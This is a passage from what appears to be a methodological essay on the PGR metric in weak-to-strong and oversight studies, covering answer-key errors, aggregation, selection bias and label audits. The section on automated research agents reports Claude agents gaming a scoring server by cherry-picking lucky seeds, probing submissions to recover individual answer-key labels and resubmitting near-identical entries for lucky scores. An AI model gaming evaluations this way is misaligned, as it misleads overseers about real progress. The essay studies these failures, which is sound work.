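| C | 65.0% | 79.0% | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| D | 75.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% | 0.60 |
| E, original key | 88.0% | 89.2% | 88.4% | 3.00 |
| E, four answers corrected | 88.4% | 89.6% | 88.0% | −3.00 |

The last row shows task E with four errors in its key corrected. On those questions, the ceiling model had given the same wrong answers as the key, while the student and the weak supervisor had answered correctly. With the corrected key, the ceiling model loses four marks and the other two gain four each, so the ceiling model goes from four questions ahead of the supervisor to four behind. The student stays 12 questions ahead of the supervisor, but its PGR changes from 3 to −3.

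Four common-sense ways of combining the tasks react very differently to this correction.

| Summary | Original key | Corrected key | Without task E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the PGRs | 1.02 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
| Median of the PGRs | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Summed gains divided by summed gaps | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Mean after clipping each PGR to 0–1 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

With the plain mean, the method looks perfect or harmful depending on four questions out of 5,000. The median moves much less. When task E drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the median shifts by one place, and it would shift no further if task E's PGR were −300. However, the median does not reflect how badly a method fails. If the student's PGR on task B fell from 0.30 to −2, the median would stay the same.

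Dividing the summed gains by the summed gaps averages the PGRs with each task weighted by its gap. Task E contributes 0.4 points to a total gap of 85.4, so it barely affects the average. But the weights depend on how each task is scored. A chess task, where guessing earns almost nothing, can have a larger gap than a task with two possible answers, and therefore more weight, only because of how it is scored.

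Clipping limits how much any one task can distort the average, but it also biases the average. Suppose a method has no effect, so its true PGR is 0 on every task. With five-point gaps, 1,000 items per task, accuracies near 0.8 and independent errors, its measured PGRs have a standard error of about 0.36. Clipping turns the negative ones into zeros and keeps the positive ones, so the method averages about 0.14 no matter how many tasks the study covers. For a method that truly matches the ceiling, clipping biases the average downward.

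Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, averaged ratios that resemble PGR but use a perfect score as the ceiling. They used the geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root. They chose it to reward methods that improve every benchmark, because a single result at or below the baseline makes the whole score zero. In the five-task example, the geometric mean would fall from 0.72 to 0 when the four answers changed. A gap that extends to a perfect score will rarely be as narrow as task E's, but if a method has little effect on one benchmark, chance could still bring that result down to the baseline and make the whole score zero.

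### How published studies combine and exclude tasks

Burns and colleagues sensibly reported medians over their 22 language tasks. They found that on some datasets the largest models did worse than smaller ones, even when trained on reference labels. The gap on such a dataset can be tiny or negative, and a few extreme ratios produced this way would badly distort a mean.

However, they took the median accuracy and the median PGR separately, so a PGR calculated from the plotted accuracies may differ from the reported one. When they compared stopping rules, they pooled results from every supervisor-student pairing on every task and plotted the median PGR, with error bars showing the standard error of the mean. Those bars describe a different statistic from the median, one that a few narrow-gap pairings can inflate.

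The researchers also replaced dataset names with numbers in their plots, for confidentiality, so outsiders can't match an audit of one dataset's answer key, such as Nahum and colleagues' audit of PAWS, with that dataset's PGR. The researchers tuned their methods' settings only on datasets 5 to 12, so readers can still use the numbers to check whether the methods did better on those than on the other fourteen.

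EleutherAI had 25 datasets, including two versions of SciQ, and used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It left out four, on which every model had an AUC above 0.999: three sets of ethics questions and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. There is a strong case for leaving them out, because the gap on each can't be more than 0.001, so a difference of 0.0001 in the student's AUC would move PGR by at least 0.1. Leaving them out also doesn't hide a failure, since the student did almost perfectly too.

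A rule that drops tasks for having a small measured gap is riskier, because luck affects which tasks remain. A measured gap is most likely to clear the cut-off when the weak supervisor scores low by chance and the ceiling model scores high by chance. The supervisor's low score makes the student look better than it is, while the ceiling model's high score makes it look worse, and together they pull the results towards the middle. Suppose the true gap is four points, each test has 1,000 items, and the researchers drop every task with a measured gap under four points. On the remaining tasks, a student with a true PGR of 0 will average about 0.12, and a student with a true PGR of 1 will average about 0.88.

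Errors in the answer key can also bias which tasks are kept. The gap widens if the ceiling model shares the key's mistakes and narrows if the weak supervisor does, so a task is more likely to be kept in the first case.

Dropping results because the PGR itself looks extreme is even worse, since it removes the failures directly. EleutherAI came close to this in one graph, which cut off some extremely low PGRs from its experiments with probes (simple classifiers trained on the large model's internal activations). The cropping made the probes look better than they were, but EleutherAI disclosed it beside the graph and still concluded that the probes did poorly.

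EleutherAI's test of the confidence loss shows how much the choice of statistical test can affect the apparent strength of the evidence. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 remaining datasets. A t-test, which is based on the mean difference, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.135. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranking of the differences by size, gave 0.079. EleutherAI considered both results weak evidence. A sign test, which ignores size and counts the wins, would give 0.013. The evidence looks weaker when the test gives more weight to the size of the differences, presumably because the loss substantially reduced performance on a few datasets. Someone who chose the test after seeing these results could have presented the evidence as either weak or fairly strong.

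### Why the best of many ratios is too high

When researchers try several methods and report the one with the highest score, that score is too high on average, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its size for normally distributed errors. If the candidates are all equally good, the best of 4 measured scores is on average about 1.03 standard errors above the true score, and the best of 16 is about 1.77 above.

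The table converts this into PGR for students with accuracies near 0.8 on 1,000 items, treating their errors as independent. A single score then has a standard error of 1.26 points.

| Gap | Overstatement of PGR, best of 4 | Overstatement of PGR, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 5 points | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2 points | 0.65 | 1.12 |

The winner of the 16 students gains the same 2.2 points of accuracy by luck in each row, and only the gap differs. In practice, the students answer the same questions and agree on most of them, which makes the overstatement smaller. Luck in the supervisor's and ceiling model's scores does not affect which student wins.

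Real differences between the methods also reduce the effect, because the winner then owes more to merit. If the true PGRs have a standard deviation of s and the measurement errors a standard deviation of e, Hu and Tang's formula for the overstatement comes to

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, and so on. With a five-point gap, 16 candidates, and true differences as large as the errors, the overstatement is about 0.32 instead of 0.45.

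Hu and Tang measured the effect in programs that improve themselves. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. With a five-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, even an excess of 1 to 5 points in the student's score would add 0.2 to 1.0 to PGR.

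Testing on new questions exposes this kind of luck, but only if their answers don't repeat the old key's mistakes. Suppose a researcher tries fifty methods on preference data whose annotators favoured long replies. The highest-scoring method may be the one that happens to favour long replies most. It will also do well on new pairs marked by the same annotators, because they will have favoured long replies there too. A new test from the same source can therefore show that a result isn't luck without showing that the method judges replies well.

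### AI agents that searched for a high PGR

Selection matters most in studies such as Wen and colleagues', in which nine Claude agents spent a combined 800 hours looking for ways to raise PGR. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

The researchers built three sets of questions, each question with two possible answers. In the chat set, a model had to predict which of two replies people preferred. In the other two, it had to classify a solution to a mathematics or programming problem as correct or incorrect. Each set had one test similar to the training data and one that differed from it. For chat, the similar test came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the different one came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The different test for mathematics used problems from AIME, an American competition,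 and the one for programming used harder problems than those in training.

The agents worked only on the chat set. They never saw its labels, but they could check their predictions on the scoring server any number of times. They therefore had far more chances to score well by luck than the two researchers who tuned methods by hand, so the winner's curse inflates the agents' 0.97 more than the researchers' 0.23.

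How much luck inflates the best PGR depends on the gap, and neither the technical post nor Anthropic's plainer account gives the accuracies behind its PGRs. Suppose the agents had tried 1,000 equally good students on a test of 1,000 items. The luckiest would score about 4.1 points too high. With a 20-point gap, that would add about 0.2 to PGR, which could turn a true 0.77 into 0.97 but is far too little to explain the rise from 0.23. With a five-point gap, it would add about 0.8, enough to explain the whole rise. Anthropic describes the gap as substantial, which favours the 20-point case. However, preference tasks often have modest gaps, and with a ten-point gap the same luck would add about 0.4.

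It should be possible to settle this from the released code. According to *automated-w2s-research*, SourcePulse's summary of the repository, the code calculates PGR from accuracies and comes with the labelled data. Another summary, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, says the release also includes the results of the hand-tuned methods. Anyone who reran the supervisor and the ceiling model could work out the gap.

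### How the agents used the scoring server

Some agents exploited the server on purpose. In an extreme case, an agent kept the best of many random seeds, used that model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Part of the resulting gain in PGR is luck on those particular test items and would vanish on new ones. The rest is real and would survive, because some seeds do produce better models. But the agent found those models by checking against the reference labels, which a supervisor of a superhuman system wouldn't have, so even the real gain doesn't show what weak supervision alone can do. Stopping a student's training at its best score on the reference labels creates a similar problem.

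Agents also worked out individual labels. If an agent submits the same predictions twice and changes only one answer, the PGR goes up or down, and the direction shows the key's label for that item. Wen and colleagues found agents doing this for the five items they were least sure of. On a test of 1,000 items with a 20-point gap, each item is worth 0.005 of PGR, so five labels could add at most 0.025. But with 1,001 submissions, an agent could recover the entire key, including its mistakes, and then score 100% against it. Its PGR would be well above 1 and would give no information about its method.

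The researchers report that limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was very tight, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and kept using the tricks.

Other tricks didn't depend on luck or on mistakes in the key. On the mathematics set, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the programming set, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, and one grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models' solutions were right more often. Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified such entries. It gives using the most common answer and running the code as examples, but doesn't say whether it also disqualified entries for choosing among seeds.

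Some of the gain may also come from averaging models, which is legitimate but complicates the comparison. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 models trained with different seeds, and such averages usually outperform a single model. If the ceiling was a single model, as the study's description suggests, a fairer ceiling would be an average of 16 models trained on reference labels, which would lower the PGR.

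### What the transfer tests support

When the researchers applied the agents' best method to the other two sets, it had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, the latter still about twice the result of the best hand-tuned method. A second method from the chat set had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

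This is the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement. Luck on a set of chat replies can't help a method with mathematics problems, and neither can a bias toward long replies learned from the chat annotators. If the 0.97 had been mostly luck, the method's scores on both new sets should have fallen close to the hand-tuned results, and they didn't.

The exact figures are less trustworthy. The researchers could retune each method's settings for the new sets, but not change its components, and they don't report how many settings they tried. If they chose the settings by PGR on the test items, the winner's curse applies again on a smaller scale. A method might also do well by exploiting a pattern in the dataset. The researchers warn that their tests on different data don't rule this out, because some methods that exploited such patterns on mathematics and programming did well on those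 tests too.

Errors in the key are more plausible for the chat result than for the other two, where an answer is usually right or wrong. Land and Bikel found many suspect labels in part of RM-Bench, so some of the agents' PGR on chat may reflect agreement with doubtful labels. It's hard to say whether this raises or lowers the figure. If the ceiling model had learned habits from the HelpSteer annotators that the student couldn't have known about, the student's PGR against those annotators' labels would be too low, and 0.97 would be even more impressive. But an agent that can check its score at will could find such habits, and a method that picked them up would gain on every pair where they decide the label.

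The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence than it looks, in either direction. The best setup gained 0.5 points on a test of how well it predicted which replies people found helpful, a gain the researchers judged to be within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's results had vanished in production, and Anthropic's own summary calls the method tried there the agents' most effective one. But the technical post calls it one of the top ideas and identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, so the trial apparently never tested the method that scored 0.97. The method it did test estimates how likely each weak label is to be right, given the large model's own prediction, and trains on the corrected labels.

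The researchers blame the large model's untrained preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels, but they had tried only one simple way of eliciting them. A gain of half a point is compatible with either no effect or a small real one. On a ten-point gap, that gain is a PGR of 0.05.

### Outside criticism and later runs

The closest thing to an outside critique of the study is a general argument about this kind of research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), writing from the UK's AI Security Institute, cite the study as an example of agents optimising against alignment metrics. They argue that people then have to judge whether the agents have improved the underlying property or only the metric, and that people are often bad at this. They think optimisation makes the judgement harder because the errors that survive it tend to be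 the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They don't reanalyse the PGRs, but their argument applies well to a key with systematic errors, since a method that has learned the errors will look like an improvement to anyone who checks it against the same key.

Other agents have behaved similarly. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the research group Arcadia Impact describes several runs, each with four to six Claude agents submitting a couple of hundred results to a leaderboard that scored them on hidden data. In one run, an agent decided that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score. In another, where a language model graded the work, every agent ended up resubmitting the same text for the same reason. A commenter on the post had told Claude Fable that its true goal was a separate hidden test, and had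 given it 20 submissions. The last 13 were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

Two of the researchers from the PGR study changed the design in their next study, the work on alignment failures by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents in that study submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never see the test questions, so they can't flip one answer at a time to learn its label. The researchers choose a method by its score on a benchmark hidden from the agents, then evaluate it with an open-ended audit that plays no part in the choice. They also concede that the agents' headline score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. For 150 equally good methods with independent errors, the bias would be about 2.6 standard errors.

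## What changes when the ceiling is a human expert or a perfect score?

When PGR is calculated with an assumed ceiling of 100%, random errors in the answer key lower the score instead of cancelling out. Using the experts' measured score as the ceiling avoids this problem, but PGR then depends on whether the experts give the same wrong answers as the key.

Suppose that on a yes-or-no test, non-experts are truly right on 60% of questions alone and on 88% with an AI assistant. Against a perfect score, PGR is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. Now let a random 5% of the key be wrong. By the two-option formula, (1 − 2η)A + η, the two scores become 0.59 and 0.842, while the assumed ceiling stays at 1. So

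observed PGR = (0.842 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.252 / 0.41 ≈ 0.61

The improvement shrinks by a tenth, but the gap grows from 40 points to 41. Even someone who answered every question correctly would match the key only 95% of the time and get a PGR of 0.36/0.41, or about 0.88.

We can recover the true ratio by replacing the ceiling of 1 with 1 − η, the score a flawless person would get against this key. The PGR is then 0.252/0.36, or 0.70 again. This correction works for random errors with any number of answer options. A ceiling of 1 distorts PGR more when the baseline is high. If the non-experts were already right on 90% of questions, a flawless overseer would get a PGR of only 0.64 with that ceiling.

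The choice of ceiling matters even with a perfect key. If experts are right 92.5% of the time and their score is the ceiling, the same non-expert scores give a PGR of 0.28/0.325, or 0.86, instead of the 0.70 they give when the ceiling is a perfect score. Both figures are correct. The method removed 70% of the non-experts' errors and closed 86% of the gap between them and the experts.

### Experts who agree or disagree with the key

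People who wrote the key will score close to 100% against it, even where it is wrong. Experts who learned from the same sources will too, to a lesser degree. This makes the ceiling too high and PGR too low. Independent experts lose a point whenever they rightly reject a keyed answer, which makes the ceiling too low and PGR too high.

If 5% of items in the same example are mis-keyed, and the non-experts get half of those right with or without help, the errors don't change the non-experts' scores. Experts who share every mistake in the key will score 97.5% instead of 92.5%, which lowers PGR from 0.86 to 0.75. Experts who reject every mistake will score 87.5%, which raises PGR to 1.02, so the non-experts appear to have overtaken them. With 2% of items mis-keyed, PGR ranges from 0.81 to 0.92.

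*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset used in several oversight studies, has an independent expert score. It contains multiple-choice questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The key is a majority vote of people who had read the whole text, and it differs from the question writer's own answer about 4% of the time. To estimate human accuracy, the researchers gave 367 questions to new readers, three per question, whose answers did not count towards the key. The new readers' majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The mismatches on the other 6.5% could be the readers' mistakes or errors in the key, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

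When there is no separate answer key, researchers often compare each expert with the rest of the panel. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) scores each of three experts against the median of the other two, but scores models against the median of all three. The median of three ratings is less noisy and therefore easier to predict, so the expert ceiling is too low. The paper warns that a model can reach this ceiling without matching an individual expert.

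A model can score well above a human-expert ceiling. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports that an AI judge's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the experts themselves. Averaging several experts' judgments removes much of their individual noise, so a consistent judge can be closer to the average than most of the experts are, without being a better expert.

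### Sandwiching studies

Bowman and colleagues gave non-experts a chat assistant for two sets of questions. On one of them, MMLU, the non-experts' scores imply a PGR of 0.55. The 90% ceiling is what MMLU's creators supposed a committee of experts would score. Nobody gave experts the 100 questions in the experiment, so errors in the key lowered the non-experts' scores but not the ceiling. If the experts' true accuracy is 90% and 2% of the keys are wrong at random, experts would have scored 88.3% against the key, and PGR would be 0.59. With 5% wrong, they would have scored 85.7%, and PGR would be 0.64. An error rate in this range is plausible for MMLU, given the audit described earlier. Pilot runs had also turned up recurring formatting errors in the dataset, and its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the experiment.

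The second task used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, too short to read the story, so participants had to question an assistant that had the text. Their average accuracy rose from 48.6% alone to 76.8% with the assistant. With the 93.5% ceiling from Pang and colleagues, the PGR is 0.63. But that ceiling is the accuracy of a majority vote of three readers, while the other two scores are averages for individuals. The accuracy of the four participants' confidence-weighted majority vote rose from 50.0% to 86.0%, which gives a PGR of 0.83. Using group scores throughout therefore changes the PGR more than errors in 5% of the answer key are likely to.

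The baseline also depended partly on which participants were counted. On each task, the researchers left out one of the five participants, who had done far better alone than the others. This is reasonable, since sandwiching needs people who lack expertise, but including that person would have raised the average unaided MMLU score from 57.2% to about 62.6%.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is closer to Cotra's original proposal. A non-expert guides a model towards a result they can't fully specify, and an expert who wasn't involved judges how well the output fits the intention. There is no answer key, but the expert's mistakes and tastes affect the score in the same way that errors in a key would.

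### Debate with human and model judges

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less capable or less informed judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on QuALITY. The debaters had the story, and the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they chose. Language-model judges were right 48% of the time with no help, about 76% after a debate, and 92.5% when they could read the story themselves. The paper reports a PGR of about 60% for debate. It measured all three scores against the same key, so random errors should cancel.

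As noted at the start of this section, human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. The study reports no PGR for them and included no human experts, so their PGR depends on the ceiling chosen. It is 0.97 with the 89% that Pang and colleagues measured on hard questions, 0.86 with the language model's 92.5%, and 0.70 with a perfect score.

The way Khan and colleagues filtered their questions suggests that 0.97 is too high. They kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the keyed answer and called the question unambiguous, and the writer's answer matched the key. They also cut the options from four to two. Both steps make the questions easier for someone who has read the story, and the researchers expect 89% to be a lower bound. When they pooled the votes of up to six human debate judges, none of whom had read the story, accuracy reached 95% to 98%. The original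 annotators' score can't serve as the ceiling either, because the filter guarantees that it is 100%.

The filter should also have removed most wrong keys, since the writer and at least three careful readers would all have had to miss the error. Any that remain are probably mistakes that careful readers share. The human debate test had only 47 questions, and the researchers measured the unaided baseline in a separate experiment with 24. One mis-keyed question would therefore be about 2% of the first test or 4% of the second.

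In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Gemini model for mathematics solutions that convinced a weaker judge. The model reached a peak accuracy of 72.63% with no opponent and 74.74% with a critic arguing against its solutions. The ceiling was 77.30%, the accuracy of the same kind of model when rewarded for matching the reference answers. The gap was therefore under five points, and the reported PGR was 45%. If the ceiling were a perfect score, the same improvement would give a PGR of 8%.

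The baseline here is also unusual because it is a trained model rather than the weak judge. If the baseline were the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, as the weak model's was in the original weak-to-strong experiment, PGR would be 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without it.

The next table shows how far errors in the key could move three of these ratios. It assumes that the errors leave the first two scores unchanged overall. Each range gives the corrected PGR, from a lower end where the ceiling group rejected every wrong answer in the key to an upper end where it gave all the same wrong answers.

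| Experiment | Baseline | With the method | Ceiling | PGR | 2% mis-keyed | 5% mis-keyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed QuALITY with an assistant, majority votes | 50.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 0.83 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| Debate on QuALITY, model judges | 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 0.62 | 0.59 to 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Debate training on mathematics | 72.6% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.79 | 0.22 to no gap at all |

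These are extreme cases, and the last row is probably the least realistic. The mathematics problems ask for a final answer and don't offer options, so a model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. Ambiguous wording is a more likely issue, because the ceiling model could have learned the problem writers' conventions.

### Studies that report only accuracy

Several recent studies measure how much AI help improves human judgement without reporting a PGR or an expert score. In one of them, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The answer key came from "high quality human raters". The participants' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the study used the AI's rating where the AI was confident, and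 otherwise the votes of people who had seen its evidence.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a PGR of 0.28 against a perfect score. The low starting point is partly deliberate, since about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. With a baseline of 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, the PGR would be 0.15.

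*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about Covid-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. The table uses a perfect score as the ceiling for all three studies. The last two columns correct for random errors in the answer key by lowering the ceiling to 98% or 95%.

| Task | Before or without AI help | With AI help | PGR against 100% | If 2% of keys are wrong | If 5% of keys are wrong |
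|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking sentences | 80.6% | 91.3% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Little-known technologies | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Covid-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The correction is large only for fact-checking, where the baseline is high and a 5% error rate would account for a quarter of the apparent gap. Systematic errors could also matter there, because if many websites repeat the same false claim, the people who wrote the key and the AI that searched the web may both have believed it.

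Researchers can avoid many errors in the answer key by choosing tasks that a program can mark. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles because most other benchmarks were too easy or "noisily labeled". A solution to a programming problem counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, although the tests can miss a bug. Adding a critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models but did not help the other two. Macro-F1 averages the judge's scores for spotting correct answers and for spotting incorrect ones. A PGR computed from macro-F1 would lack the protection against random key errors that accuracy has on a balanced test, because those errors affect a judge's F1 differently depending on how many answers the judge accepts.

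### When the reference answer is disputed

Rahman and colleagues chose Covid-19 because people hold strong and conflicting beliefs about it. They took 121 claims from a dataset that experts had labelled by checking claims against journal articles, and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Each judge gave an answer, questioned two AI debaters over three rounds, and answered again.

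The judges' starting scores are evidence that the key doesn't simply record mainstream opinion, as a reader who distrusts the journals might suspect it does. Before debate, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. If the key followed mainstream opinion closely, the mainstream judges should have had a much larger lead. Debate also raised both groups' scores by roughly seven points.

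Still, a few errors in the answer key could matter because the improvement is small. Suppose six of the 121 claims, or 5%, are mis-keyed, and the judges split evenly on them before the debate. If debate then brings 80% of judges to the right answer on those claims, the study marks those judges wrong, and the true PGR is 0.27 instead of 0.19. If debate instead brings 80% of them to the key's wrong answer, the true PGR is 0.11.

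Some claims may have no settled answer. The usual remedy is to drop them, and the researchers did screen out claims that they couldn't verify or that depended heavily on timing. But dropping every claim that informed people dispute would defeat the purpose of a study about controversial claims.

A measured expert ceiling would still depend on which experts were chosen. A panel that relies on the same journal articles as the answer key might score close to 100%, which would leave PGR at about 0.19. A panel that agreed with the key on only 80% of claims would raise PGR to 0.41, even though the judges' answers hadn't changed. The same problem would arise with the climate claims that Rahman and colleagues tested using only AI judges.

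## How can a study check its ratio, and what should it report?

A study can check its PGR by re-labelling only the test items on which the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model don't all give the same answer. The other items can't affect the ratio, even if their keys are wrong.

### Why only disagreement items matter

As before, w, s and c are the three models' marks on an item, each 1 if the model's answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The student's improvement, S − W, is the average of s − w over all the items, and the gap is the average of c − w. If all three models give the same answer to an item, they get the same mark whatever the key is. The item then adds zero to both averages, and correcting its key changes neither.

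PGR therefore depends only on the disagreement items. For the same reason, a student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of 0 whatever the answer key contains, as long as the performance gap is not zero.

The result holds for accuracy with any number of answer options, and for squared error on numerical answers. It doesn't hold for ROC AUC, the measure EleutherAI used, because AUC compares each item with all the items of the other class, and the models may rank those items differently. It is only approximate for balanced accuracy, because correcting an item's key moves the item to the other class and changes the size of both classes.

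The three scores alone limit how many disagreement items there can be. There must be at least as many as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and there can't be more than the total number of answers marked wrong across the three models, because models that disagree can't all be marked right. On a test of 1,000 items with scores of 850, 880 and 900, there are between 50 and 370 disagreement items.

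### A worked audit

Suppose those are the scores of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The PGR is 30/50, or 0.6. The models disagree on 200 questions, and because there are only two possible answers, one model differs from the other two on each of these questions.

| Model that differs from the other two | Items | Key matches that model | Key matches the other two |
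|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 110 | 30 | 80 |
| Student | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Ceiling model | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Reviewers re-label the 200 questions and correct 20 keys. Ten of the old keys had matched only the weak supervisor's answers, and ten had matched only the ceiling model's. Correcting the first ten takes ten marks from the weak supervisor and gives ten each to the student and the ceiling model. Correcting the other ten takes ten marks from the ceiling model and gives ten each to the student and the weak supervisor. The weak supervisor therefore stays at 850 and the ceiling model at 900, but the student rises from 880 to 900. The improvement and the gap are now both 50 items, so correcting 2% of the key has raised the PGR from 0.6 to 1.0.

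The new scores may not be true accuracies, because some of the other 800 keys may also be wrong. Any such errors shift all three scores by the same amount, so the audit still gives the correct differences between them.

The next table shows how much the direction of an error matters. Each row starts from the original scores and corrects ten keys, or 1% of the test.

| Model that differs from the other two | Old key matched | Student's improvement | Gap | PGR |
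|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | that model | 50 | 70 | 0.71 |
| Weak supervisor | the other two | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Student | that model | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Student | the other two | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Ceiling model | that model | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Ceiling model | the other two | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |

Researchers can work out figures like these before they re-label anything. Here, 10 wrong keys could hide the fact that the student matches the ceiling, 15 could account for the student's whole improvement, and 25 could account for the whole gap. If researchers know only that at most 20 keys are wrong, the true PGR could be anything from −1 to 3. Audits of similar datasets can narrow that range by suggesting which patterns of error are plausible, for example whether finetuned models tend to share the key's mistakes. Researchers can then recalculate PGR for each plausible pattern using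 the bias formula given earlier. But if 200 new labels would resolve the uncertainty, getting them is usually better.

### How to re-label without adding a new bias

Reviewers shouldn't see the models' answers. If they know which answer came from the ceiling model, the strongest one, they may defer to it when unsure. Suppose they wrongly defer on ten of the 25 items where the ceiling model's answer differs from both the other models' answers and the key. PGR then falls to 0.43, even if the original key had no errors (last row of the table).

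Blind reviewers also make mistakes, but if those mistakes are unrelated to which model gave which answer, they leave PGR unchanged on average, as random key errors do. A language model would be a cheaper reviewer, but it may share the misconceptions of the student and the ceiling model, and then its mistakes wouldn't be random.

It also helps to hide the original key from reviewers, as Nahum and colleagues did in their audit, and to mix in some items on which all three models agree. Otherwise reviewers may guess that every keyed answer is suspect. The extra items also give an estimate of how often the rest of the key is wrong.

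The selection of items to check also has to be even-handed. Researchers who believe in a new method will naturally want to check the items it supposedly got wrong. Suppose a fifth of the keys are wrong in every cell of the first table, 40 in all. Correcting all 40 leaves PGR at 0.6. Correcting only the 17 for which the student was marked wrong raises it to 54/52, or 1.04, because the student keeps the marks it didn't deserve. Examining only apparent failures, as the physics audit described earlier did, is a reasonable way to find out whether a model's failures are real, but it would bias a PGR.

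If there are too many disagreement items to re-label, reviewers can check a random sample from each of the six cells and scale up the results. In the example, checking half of each cell would give the corrected PGR an additional standard error of about 0.1. If an item has no clear answer, the study can drop it from all three scores and report PGR with and without such items.

A study that compares several students needs new labels for every item on which any of the models disagree. It should collect them after the methods are final, or researchers may tune their methods to the corrected key. The ceiling model may have learned mistakes from its own training labels. The new labels stop the test from counting those mistakes as correct, but they don't fix the model.

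### Testing the gap and calculating error bars

Before dividing by the gap, a study should test whether it is clearly above zero. In the worked example, the weak supervisor's and ceiling model's marks differ on 160 items, which gives the five-point gap a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gap is almost four times its standard error, so it is large enough to divide by. If a gap is within two standard errors of zero, it is better to report the student's improvement in points, with a Fieller interval for the ratio if readers want one.

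Researchers can plan for this with the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the formula becomes

number of items = 7.85 × variance of (c − w) / gap²

If the two models' marks differ on 16% of items, detecting a five-point gap takes about 500 items and detecting a two-point gap takes about 3,100. Estimating PGR precisely takes more, since with 500 items the PGR in the example would still have a standard error of about 0.25.

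The error bars should cover both the choice of test items and the training. One way to do this is to resample both together:

1. Draw test items at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. If several items come from the same question or passage, draw them as a group.
2. Draw training runs for the models in the same way, keeping each student with the supervisor whose labels it learned from.
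3. Calculate the improvement and the gap from these draws, and repeat a few thousand times.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls resampling unnecessary for an ordinary average but allows it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes, which seems to include a ratio based on several training runs. When the gap is small, the spread of the resampled ratios is unreliable, so it is safer to use the resamples to estimate the variances and covariances that a Fieller interval needs. Training more than three times is also worthwhile, because resampling three runs gives, on average, only two-thirds of the true variance between runs.

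Keeping related items together can greatly increase the standard error. DROP is a reading test with many questions about each passage. In the same guide, accounting for shared passages raised the standard error of a DROP score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Several datasets in the original weak-to-strong experiment also ask more than one question about a passage.

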